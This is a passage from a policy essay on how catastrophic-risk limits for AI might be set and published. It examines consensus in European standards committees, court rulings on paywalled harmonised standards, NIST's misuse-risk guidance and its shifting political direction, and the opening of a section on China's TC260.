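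Disagreement about probabilities can be just as hard to resolve. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. After months of exchanging arguments, the median specialist said about 1% and the median forecaster about 0.01%. Estimates might be closer together for the attacks a threshold would cover, which are much less extreme than extinction.

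Suppose half of a committee thinks a model would add one attack every 250 years and the other half thinks it would add one every 25,000 years. All of them agree that society should tolerate at most one in 1,000 years. If they average the two yearly rates, they get one attack in about 500 years, and the developer has to restrict the model. If they take the geometric mean, which gives the midpoint between numbers that differ by large factors, they get one in 2,500 years, and the model passes. There are respectable arguments for both methods, so the committee might agree on values and still split over a statistical convention.

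Members of a standards body might agree to leave the calculation to each developer. Consensus rules favour delegations that are content with the outcome when no agreement is reached. If a draft on catastrophic risk fails or passes without a numerical threshold, AI companies continue to set their own, so a delegation that prefers this has little reason to compromise.

### JTC 21's delays and shortcuts

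None of the AI standards was ready by the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen that November, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. Disagreement probably contributed too, since there were at least 400 requests to reopen decisions on the risk management standard. ETUC did not report how many of these requests concerned acceptable risk, so the delays are only weak evidence that consensus breaks down over values.

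The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had already agreed on exceptional measures in October, including handing the six most delayed drafts to a small group. They also agreed that if an enquiry vote was positive and the committee skipped the final vote, it would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Normally, a committee can skip the final vote only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. Postponing every comment would automatically meet that condition, even if some comments pointed out real faults.

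The committee found other ways to save time. It put strict time limits on resolving comments in its new calendar, and to finish the risk management standard sooner, it set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to return to in 2026. The Commission also promised to assess each requested draft before the public enquiry, which could save a committee from adopting a text that the Commission would then refuse to cite.

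CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as a temporary response to urgent demand for standards that companies need in order to comply with the AI Act. It said the small group would consist of experts already active in JTC 21, the working groups would see each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. It had also consulted the Annex III organisations, and the Commission supported the measures.

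These are fair arguments, and a small group often writes a clearer document than a large one. But choosing from "already-active" experts favours people who have time to take part. Gornet found that large companies' experts tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money. Deferring comments to the next version is a more serious problem. If a member of the public correctly identified a dangerous gap during the enquiry, the Commission could still cite the text unchanged, and companies could rely on it until a revision appeared.

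This procedure may be acceptable for a standard on keeping logs if the alternative is no standard. It would not be acceptable for a catastrophic-risk limit, because a few experts could choose the limit and, unless the national bodies rejected the whole draft, no enquiry comment could change it before it took effect.

### Six years and eighteen doublings

The European Commission puts the average time to produce a European standard at six years. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 18 times in six years, growing about 262,000-fold. If models could complete tasks that take a person an hour at the start, they could complete tasks that take about 130 years of full-time work by the end.

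That forecast is poor because it extends a trend far beyond any task anyone has tested. METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months, or roughly ten doublings in six years. The average development time for standards also covers every kind of product, and EN 18286 took just over three years. Task length mostly measures software work, and a model might become a far better programmer without becoming much more useful to a novice trying to grow a virus.

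The comparison is still a good reason not to write a particular set of test questions into a standard, since every new model might answer them all by the time CEN published it. A limit on the yearly chance of an attack would go out of date much more slowly, because the number of deaths people will tolerate does not change every four months. Slow procedures are therefore a bigger problem for choosing tests, which consensus otherwise suits well, than for setting an acceptable probability, which consensus does not suit well.

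Cutting out votes would not make the process much faster. CEN's enquiry and final vote take a total of 20 weeks, about 6% of a six-year process, and most of the rest is spent drafting the text and settling comments. For urgent needs, ISO can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which requires one eight-week ballot and a simple majority and lasts at most six years. This type of document might suit a test method. Legislatures can also be slow. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

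### The case for slow agreement

Slow procedures give people time to find mistakes. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment, which few parliaments do. The 400 requests on the risk management standard delayed it, but some may have exposed faults that would otherwise have surfaced only after companies had built their systems around the text.

The voting thresholds also protect minorities and prevent a few AI-producing countries from pushing a lax limit through CEN or SC 42 against broad opposition. A standard that passes has support from many countries, and CEN's members replace their conflicting national standards with it, so a company does not face 34 versions. Widespread support also makes companies more likely to follow a voluntary standard.

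Legislatures also adopt vague compromises, such as the wording on acceptable risk in Article 9 of the AI Act, but a parliament can settle a dispute by simple majority. A standards committee needs much broader agreement, and the easiest way to get it on a contested limit is to leave out the number.

When members cannot agree on a standard, CEN's rules let it publish a less authoritative document called a Technical Specification, or two or more that compete with each other. One could contain the 5-point limit and another the 10-point limit, each with its supporters' reasons. Neither would create a presumption of conformity, which EU law reserves for full European standards, so a public authority would still have to choose between them.

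## Whether the public can read the standard

People outside the committee might want to read both the 5-point and the 10-point text before accepting a public authority's choice between them. Anyone can read the AI Act online for free, but standards bodies sell most of the documents that explain in detail how to comply with it.

### Who sells standards, and for how much

Experts on CEN and CENELEC committees assign the rights to exploit their contributions to the two associations. The national standards bodies sell the finished text, and each sets its own price. Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money*, notes that the same standard can cost different amounts in different countries, though companies usually buy from their own country's body. ISO also sells its standards directly, and its online shop has charged about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, which is about 50 pages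 long.

The cost adds up because standards refer to one another. A job applicant in Bulgaria who wants to know whether the company behind a ranking program has the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act would need EN 18286. Because of that standard's condition on risk management, she would also need the risk management standard once CEN and CENELEC adopt it. If those two relied on two more documents for definitions and testing, and each of the four cost €150, she would pay €600, close to a month's minimum wage in Bulgaria. (The number of documents and the price are invented.) The legal scholar Michael Veale told Euronews (2024) that the standards behind one law can cost hundreds of euros.

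The experts get none of the money from sales, because their employers pay for their time. Sales help pay for the staff who run committees and edit and translate drafts. Kanevskaia cites research that CEN gets only about 4.6% of its financing from selling harmonised standards, but this is weak evidence about the finances of the national bodies, which do the selling. *The end of the “paywall” for standards*, an article from KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, reports that BSI in Britain, AFNOR in France and AENOR in Spain now earn most of their revenue from certification, test marks and training. Germany's national body, DIN, has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality as a moderator.

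ETSI, the telecommunications body, distributes its standards for free but keeps the copyright. It can afford to because many companies pay it high membership fees.

### The request for toy standards

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four CEN standards, three on toys, including chemistry sets, and one on testing for nickel in items that touch the skin. A 2001 EU regulation gives the public a right to documents that EU institutions hold, but an institution must refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused because of CEN's copyright and, according to ILPLab (2025), its licensing agreements with the European standards organisations.

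The non-profits went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and lost in 2021. They argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott*, so copyright could not keep them from the public. The General Court found no overriding principle of access to the law that would justify harming CEN's commercial interests.

On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. The judges relied first on the Commission's control over the process, as the Court had in *James Elliott*, and reasoned that the Commission brings a standard into EU law by citing it. They also noted that EU chemicals law made the nickel test compulsory. Manufacturers could in theory ignore the toy standards, but the judges thought that proving safety another way could be so slow and expensive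 as to be difficult or even impossible.

The judges then considered people other than toy manufacturers. Anyone who wants to challenge the presumption of conformity has to read the standard, because they must show either that the product does not meet it or that it is inadequate. The judges also reasoned that everyone must have free access to EU law because the EU is founded on the rule of law. They concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. Kanevskaia observes that they did not weigh that interest against CEN's income, because under the regulation an overriding public interest removes the exception to disclosure.

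### What the judges left open

The non-profits had also argued that copyright cannot protect standards in EU law at all, and Advocate General Medina had largely agreed. The judges said they did not need to decide this. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC responded the same day with *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). Euronews reported that the non-profits' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System".

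The judges also did not decide whether the EU must publish standards in full or only hand them over on request. Alexandru Soroiu's Verfassungsblog commentary *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues for full publication. The Court recalled its 2022 tobacco judgment, under which standards bind the general public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. It also treated free access to the law as a requirement separate from transparency about documents. People should be able to find out their rights without having to file a request. However, the case was about a refused request, and the Court ordered only a proper answer to it. Kanevskaia finds it curious that the Court looked at the standards' legal effects but did not demand publication.

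The narrower reading fits the Court's order, but Soroiu's fits the Court's reasoning better. People who don't know that a standard exists won't ask for it, and a legislature would not be allowed to release a tax law only to those who requested it.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman it accepts that it must disclose standards it has cited, but not the drafts and minutes behind them. With the hypothetical 10-point limit, people could see the number during the public enquiry, perhaps years before it applied. They would not have a right to see it again until the Commission had given it legal effect, and they might never learn why the committee chose 10 points rather than 5.

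### Free to read, with conditions

The Commission and CEN-CENELEC decided to provide the four standards through read-only portals run by the national bodies, according to Danish Standards' *Public access portal related to case C-588/21 P is now accessible*. In Sweden, SIS's *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* grants registered users access only for their own information, keeps the copyright notice, and says the terms may change. In Germany, DIN takes "access" to mean reading a standard on screen, and people must buy a licence to download or print it.

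Free access is also limited. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN offered 446 for free reading, about 12% of the harmonised ones. KAN reports that taxpayers in Slovenia help fund the national standards body so that everyone can read harmonised standards for free.

The second tobacco judgment, in April 2026, set more specific requirements. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that access to the ISO methods must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must bear the cost when its legislature imposes duties through international standards to protect interests such as health. The foundation that brought the case gained nothing for itself. In a final ruling, the Dutch appeals tribunal has since annulled the Rotterdam court's order to the regulator, as Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA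 hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the April judgment, saying it confirmed their approach and left copyright untouched. They see no immediate duty to publish the standards in the Official Journal, according to *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, a notice from the compliance software company IBF Solutions. The Court did not rule on copyright, but it is less clear that their portals provide "general" and "effective" access when readers must register, cannot print the text, and in Germany can find only one in eight harmonised standards.

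ISO and IEC are challenging the policy in court. In September 2024 the Commission decided to release some of their international standards to people who had requested them. In December the two associations brought case T-631/24, which still appears to be pending in late 2026. According to the EU General Court's official notice of the case, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the March 2024 judgment covered only harmonised standards, that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest extended to theirs, and that it did not consult them. They also argue that the Commission took their property without compensation and offered the texts to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

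The April 2026 judgment weakens the standards bodies' public-interest argument, at least for ISO standards named in EU law, but strengthens their claim to be paid. This matters for AI because many European standards copy all or part of an ISO or IEC text. If JTC 21 built its test for biological risk on an ISO document, readers could find the limit for free but still have to pay to learn how laboratories measure it.

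### Veeck, ASTM and UpCodes

American courts have dealt with the same problem through copyright law. In 1997 Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about north Texas, bought a set of model building codes for $72 and posted them as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted them. The private organisation that wrote the codes objected. In 2002 the federal appeals court for Texas held that once a town enacts a model code, the code's text is law and anyone may copy it. But the judges distinguished this from laws that merely refer to an outside standard, such as the medical billing codes that federal agencies require doctors to use.

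Regulations usually name technical standards without reproducing them, which makes the standards harder for the public to read. In 2013, ASTM and two other standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of standards online. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards that federal or state law incorporates by reference is fair use. Fair use is an American defence that permits some copying of protected works, and courts apply it by weighing four factors.

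The judges found that Public.Resource.Org's purpose was to inform people about the law, and that the standards, once incorporated, had much the same function as legal text. Although it had copied whole documents, those documents had become law in full. On the remaining factor, harm to the market, the organisations could not quantify their losses even though the copies had been online for years. The court did not decide whether incorporation ends copyright. The US Supreme Court had held in 2020 that legislators cannot own copyright in what they write in that role, but members of a private committee are not legislators.

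UpCodes is a harder case because it is a business. It lets people read building codes for free and charges for extra tools. The organisation behind most American building codes sued it in New York in 2017, and ASTM sued it in Philadelphia in 2024. KAN reports that the appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for UpCodes in April 2026, and summarises the ruling as meaning that private standards largely forfeit copyright once a state incorporates them verbatim. But KAN also mentions fair use, which suggests a narrower ruling, because fair use is a defence needed only where copyright survives.

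Standards organisations have sought help from Congress through the Pro Codes bill, which would let them keep copyright in standards that become law if they put the text online for free viewing. In July 2024 a majority of the House of Representatives voted for the bill, but it failed because the procedure required two thirds. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. If it did, the American arrangement would be much like DIN's portal.

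### An access right and a defence compared

| | EU right of access | US fair use |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can demand | The text, from the Commission | Nothing, but others may lawfully post it |
| Which standards | Cited harmonised standards, and ISO standards that EU law makes binding | Standards that a law incorporates |
| Copying | National portals forbid it | Courts have allowed posting of whole texts |
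| Who pays | The EU, at least for standards that health laws impose | Whoever obtains and posts the copy |

A European reader can claim access to a standard from a public body that can afford to provide it. An American reader depends on a volunteer to post the standard, but once it is posted, anyone can search it, print it, quote it at length and compare editions. The American copy would be more useful to someone who wants to criticise a test method in detail.

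Neither system clearly covers a standard that no law requires but that helps a company defend itself. Texas lets a company rely on NIST's profile or on "another" recognised framework. The NIST documents are free because works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States. If a company relied on ISO/IEC 23894 instead, an injured person might have to buy that standard to find out what the company claims to have done, and a court could decide that Texas never incorporated the standard into law. Colorado's abandoned AI law would have tested this because it named ISO/IEC 42001.

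### Who should pay

Standards bodies object that free access would remove the revenue that funds their work. Kanevskaia adds that companies contribute their own ideas to a standard and may contribute less if nobody holds the rights. Copyright can also stop someone from selling an altered version as the real one, which matters when the text contains safety limits.

DIN's publishing arm told KAN that the ruling had not yet hurt its finances, partly because DIN reads the ruling narrowly and gives only limited access. This is evidence that standards bodies can afford read-only portals, but it doesn't show that they could afford full publication. The publisher also said that selling documents can no longer be its main business, whatever the courts decide, because customers increasingly expect to get them for free.

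The alternatives to sales revenue also have drawbacks. Higher membership fees, ETSI's solution, would push out the consumer groups and charities that already struggle to take part. Certification income gives a body a reason to write standards that require many certificates. Public money avoids both problems, but a body that depends on a ministry may find it harder to disagree with that ministry. France and the Netherlands already buy the rights to certain national standards that their laws refer to, so that anyone can read them.

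The funding objection is weak for a catastrophic-risk standard because so few people would buy it. Even if auditors, universities and officials joined the dozen or so major developers and brought the number of buyers to 1,000, sales at €150 a copy would bring in €150,000. That is less than the hypothetical cost of two experts' seats for the three years that EN 18286 took, and the EU could easily replace it.

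The rule-of-law argument is strong here because a limit on biological risk would have no accident record to correct it against, so reading the text would be almost the only check outsiders had. An epidemiologist could notice that the trial gave its novices only two weeks, or that the committee had assumed 50 would-be attackers a year. To know whether a particular model complied, she would still need the developer's results, which no judgment about standards gives her.

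### Clauses that would help an attacker

The strongest reason for secrecy in this field is that parts of a standard might help the people it is meant to stop. Most of a standard would not help someone plan an attack, including the harm that counts, the acceptable probability, the 10-point limit and the number of novices in the trial. The test tasks are riskier to publish, because a detailed list of the laboratory steps at which novices fail, with the help that gets them past each one, would be close to a set of instructions. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data and make the test unreliable, and a precise description of the required safeguards could show what they don't cover.

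The 2001 regulation on access to documents requires EU institutions to withhold any part of a document whose disclosure would undermine public security, but they must release the rest. Unlike the exception for commercial interests, this one applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The March 2024 judgment was about commercial interests, so it does not oblige the Commission to publish the test tasks.

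A secret rule has weaker legal force, however. In 2005 security staff in Vienna made Gottfried Heinrich leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of banned items was in an annex that the EU had never published, and in 2009 the Court of Justice held that the annex could not bind passengers. The tobacco judgments suggest that an unpublished annex could bind developers who had received a copy, but it would be awkward if a developer then used it as a defence against the victims of an attack, who were not allowed to read it. No court has decided such a case.

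In aviation security, the EU now publishes the general rules and puts sensitive details in a decision addressed to the member states, which share them with the airports and airlines that need them. A biological-risk standard could likewise contain the limit, the design of the trial and the statistics, while a public authority kept the trial's tasks secret. CEN could not keep them secret itself because its rules require it to send the whole draft to national bodies in 34 countries and then to the public.

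Secrecy would still make it harder for the public to find flaws in the standard. The Dutch foundation could challenge the smoking-machine method because it knew that the machine left the filter holes open. If the tasks in a biological trial were so hard that few novices succeeded with or without the model, every model might pass, and only people cleared to see the tasks could find out why.

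## How far governments can steer NIST guidance

A government laboratory could keep the tasks of a biological trial secret more easily than CEN could, because its staff can hold security clearances and it does not have to send drafts to 34 countries. NIST is the obvious candidate in the United States, and its AI centre has already tested unreleased models. But NIST answers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, so the administration has far more influence over NIST's work than the European Commission has over JTC 21's.

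### A laboratory without the power to regulate

NIST is a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement methods and publishes guidance. It can't issue orders to companies or fine them. Its main binding standards are those for the federal government's own computer systems, which federal agencies must follow once the Secretary of Commerce approves them.

Other authorities can still give NIST's guidance legal weight. Texas ties part of a company's defence to the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, so federal officials could change what protects a company there by rewriting the profile. Lawyers expect the guidance to carry weight in court too. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that the draft, though non-binding, could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

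American law discourages federal agencies from writing their own standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, such as ASTM and ASME. An agency may decline to use such a standard if it would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals procedure and consensus. Guidance that NIST's staff write is not a consensus standard under this definition, even if they invite public comments.

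The circular leaves agencies whatever power a statute gives them to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should have. Under its policy, agencies should use consensus standards for the methods that test whether companies meet the resulting limits. An agency with power over AI and biological risk could therefore choose the 10-point limit itself and rely on a private committee for the trial method. But no federal statute clearly gives any agency that power over general-purpose models.

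NIST also influences what private committees write. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one task group in NIST's AI consortium prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST submits to private standards bodies. NIST planned to accept qualified organisations into the consortium first come, first served, which does little to ensure the balance of interests that the circular expects of a consensus body. The private body must still follow its own procedure. But NIST, a government agency, gains an advantage by writing the first version, as JTC 21's editors do.

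### What NIST has written about catastrophic misuse

In a law on AI research, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework (House Science Committee hearing paper, 2026). NIST published it in January 2023. The framework organises an AI company's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not prescribe how much risk the company should tolerate. Under it, however, development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until the company can manage those risks. That comes close to a catastrophic-risk threshold, but the framework gives no test for when such a risk is present.

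The profile for generative AI followed in July 2024. It lists help with weapons among the risks, and suggests that organisations set their own minimum criteria for approving a release and plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable.

NIST went into more detail in AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it published in draft in July 2024 and again in January 2025. The second draft covers marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Under this draft, a developer should forecast a model's capabilities before training, based on those of similar existing models. It should then describe who might misuse the model, which steps they would have to complete, which of those steps the model would make easier, and what harm would follow. Next, it should estimate how likely and severe that harm is, taking into account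 how many malicious actors there may be.

The developer applies a limit when it plans its safeguards. Under the draft, it should consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances, which may reflect legal and regulatory obligations". Suppose two developers each estimate that their model would add one biological attack every 250 years. The first tolerates one in 1,000 years and adds safeguards until its estimate falls to that level. The second tolerates one in 100 years, documents its reasons and releases the model as it is. Both could fairly claim to have followed the draft. A developer may also revise its safeguards when its tolerance changes, for instance because it now expects greater benefits from the model.

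The draft is stricter about models that are safe only as long as nobody steals them. It recommends that developers not build such a model until the risk of theft is low enough, and that they adjust or halt development if that risk grows, but it leaves developers to decide what counts as low enough.

NIST's advice on testing is more demanding. If a red team uses a substitute task, it should be at least as easy as the real attack, so that failure is some evidence that the attack would also fail. If the testers have less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer should compensate by giving them extra access or an easier task. The developer should also consider testing the model both with and without its safeguards. A measurement laboratory is well placed to make technical choices like these.

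Commenters disagreed about how firm NIST's drafts should be. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued that a comparison based on risk estimates should not determine whether a developer deploys a model. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft.

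Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, updated March 2026) describes the project as still active in August 2025. As of December 2026 NIST does not appear to have issued a final version or withdrawn the draft.

### Changing instructions, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute to do much of this work, along with a consortium of more than 280 organisations. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not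 cover every leading developer.

The institute released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump rescinded Order 14110, one of the draft's legal foundations, and on 23 January he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw the documents agencies wrote under it. The generative AI profile, which also came from Order 14110, was unchanged in early 2026, according to the online guide *NIST AI 600-1*.

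In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to evaluate demonstrable risks, including biosecurity and chemical weapons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommended that CAISI evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including help with biological and other weapons.

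The Trump administration kept biological weapons on NIST's agenda while it attacked other parts of its predecessor's policy. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), President Trump wrote that he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Nine months after the Action Plan instructed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, no revised draft had appeared, according to the guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*.

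### What 2026 brought

CAISI began the year with work on measurement and industry standards. It published a draft on automated benchmark tests and took comments until 31 March, Executive Gov reported. In February it started an initiative to promote industry-led standards for AI agents, which act with some autonomy. Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the aim as strengthening US dominance in AI. In March CAISI agreed to help the government's purchasing agency assess AI tools (Smith (2026), *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). Companies that want to sell AI to the government may therefore care about CAISI's methods even though nobody has to follow them.

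In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, for which developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards.

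The president then gave a different agency the job of deciding on a threshold. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) called for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination. The order lists NIST only among the bodies to consult. Developers may choose to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence.

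Industry had some influence over the order's timing. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order in late May after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. The president signed the June version a few days later.

The administration can also act against a single model when there is no published threshold. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

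On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards, and agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Standards that six companies set among themselves would lack the openness, balance and appeals that Circular A-119 calls for. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. That assessment is useful, but it gives the auditors no public limit to apply.

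An order in late September directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in most official documents. By 30 September, NIST had retitled a 2017 web page about its AI work *Super intelligence*. CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

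The most worrying evidence about NIST's independence came in November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration had hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

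The claim about informal reporting rests on anonymous sources. The Associated Press also gives a more favourable view, that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. NIST is still writing guidance. On 24 November it published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift, which the invented 10-point limit would apply to, is how much a model adds to what a person could otherwise do.

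### Elected control and a stable limit

The democratic case for letting an administration redirect NIST is strong. A president, unlike a private committee, can lose the next election. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, so voters could know what they were choosing. Biden also created the AI Safety Institute through an executive agency, without any requirement from Congress. Anyone who thought he was entitled to do that can hardly object in principle when his successor changes it.

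Limits that change with each administration are also a problem, because a pathogen is as dangerous after an election as before it. A developer that plans its models years ahead can't rely on a limit that the next president may drop. Any administration will be tempted to loosen a limit when a powerful company complains, because the benefits of releasing a model come quickly and an attack may not happen before the administration leaves office.

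The record since 2023 only partly supports the worry that governments can steer NIST guidance. The text of the AI Risk Management Framework stayed the same despite a change of president and an explicit instruction to revise it, while AI 800-1 apparently stalled. The framework was already finished and came from an act of Congress, whereas AI 800-1 was a draft that relied heavily on a president's order. Leaving a draft unfinished also avoids the attention that rewriting it would attract. Neither administration's guidance contained a number for acceptable catastrophic risk, so there was no federal limit for a new president to loosen.

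Voters can reasonably expect an elected president to decide which risks NIST studies first, and a public authority has to decide how much risk to accept, but winning an election gives nobody authority over experimental results. In 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The bureau had found that AD-X2, an additive sold to revive car batteries, was useless, and Weeks complained that its scientists had ignored the market. After scientists protested, Weeks let Astin stay, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later supported the bureau's findings.

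Weeks's interference was public, which made it easier to resist. A later case was harder to detect. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, including one that the NSA had promoted. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST did not advise people to stop using the method until 2013, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness.

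Public comment did not keep the method out of the standard, but publication let outsiders find the flaw. Outsiders could not check the classified cyber threshold in Order 14409 in the same way. There are good reasons to hide the test tasks, but the reasons for hiding the threshold are much weaker, and voters who cannot see it cannot judge whether the president's officials set it sensibly. Democratic control of NIST is a good argument for published instructions, such as the Action Plan, but it gives little support to informal reporting lines or unpublished test results.

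### Comments on guidance and comments on rules

NIST publishes drafts, invites comments and often changes the text, much as a regulator does when it writes a rule. But the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 imposes duties on rulemaking that it does not impose on guidance.

| | NIST guidance | Federal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority needed | A research mandate or an instruction from the president | A statute that lets the agency regulate |
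| Duty to answer comments | None under the 1946 act | The agency must respond to significant ones |
| Effect on companies | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law refers to it | Binding, with penalties |
| Dropping it | NIST can stop work without giving reasons | The agency needs a new rule with reasons |
| Court review | Rarely available | Available to people the rule harms |

Courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. A draft is not final, and voluntary guidance seldom has legal consequences by itself. If NIST abandoned AI 800-1, a developer that had built its procedures around the draft or a charity worried about pandemics would have little chance of winning a legal challenge.

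A dispute about car safety shows how much difference a rule makes. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under President Reagan, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement before it took effect, and insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency doubted that automatic belts would work but never considered requiring airbags alone.

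Administrations could still change policy after the decision. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that an election is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess a rule's costs and benefits. The Court has since held that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. This seems a fair compromise between elected control and stability. A president could loosen a limit on AI help with biological weapons, but officials would have to explain publicly why the greater risk was acceptable.

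Rules have drawbacks too. They often take years to write, and a court can strike down a protective rule for a procedural flaw, as happened with the American rule on window blinds. A test method fixed in a regulation could also fall behind new models, whereas NIST can revise its guidance at any time.

People have until 22 February 2027 to comment on NIST's uplift draft. If the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run from its announcement, its recommendations are due three weeks before that deadline. NIST could change the draft in response to an epidemiologist's comment or a call from the Force, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would not require it to disclose which.

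## State-directed standards in China

Chinese companies cannot ignore their country's main AI safety standard the way American developers can ignore NIST's uplift guidance, whatever the final guidance contains. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises TC260, the committee that wrote the standard, and oversees the filing that a chatbot needs before it is released to the public. TC260 has also written numerical pass marks for AI models, which the European and international committees have so far avoided doing.

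### TC260 and its documents

TC260 answers to both the CAC and the Standardization Administration of China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same officials act for the party and the state.

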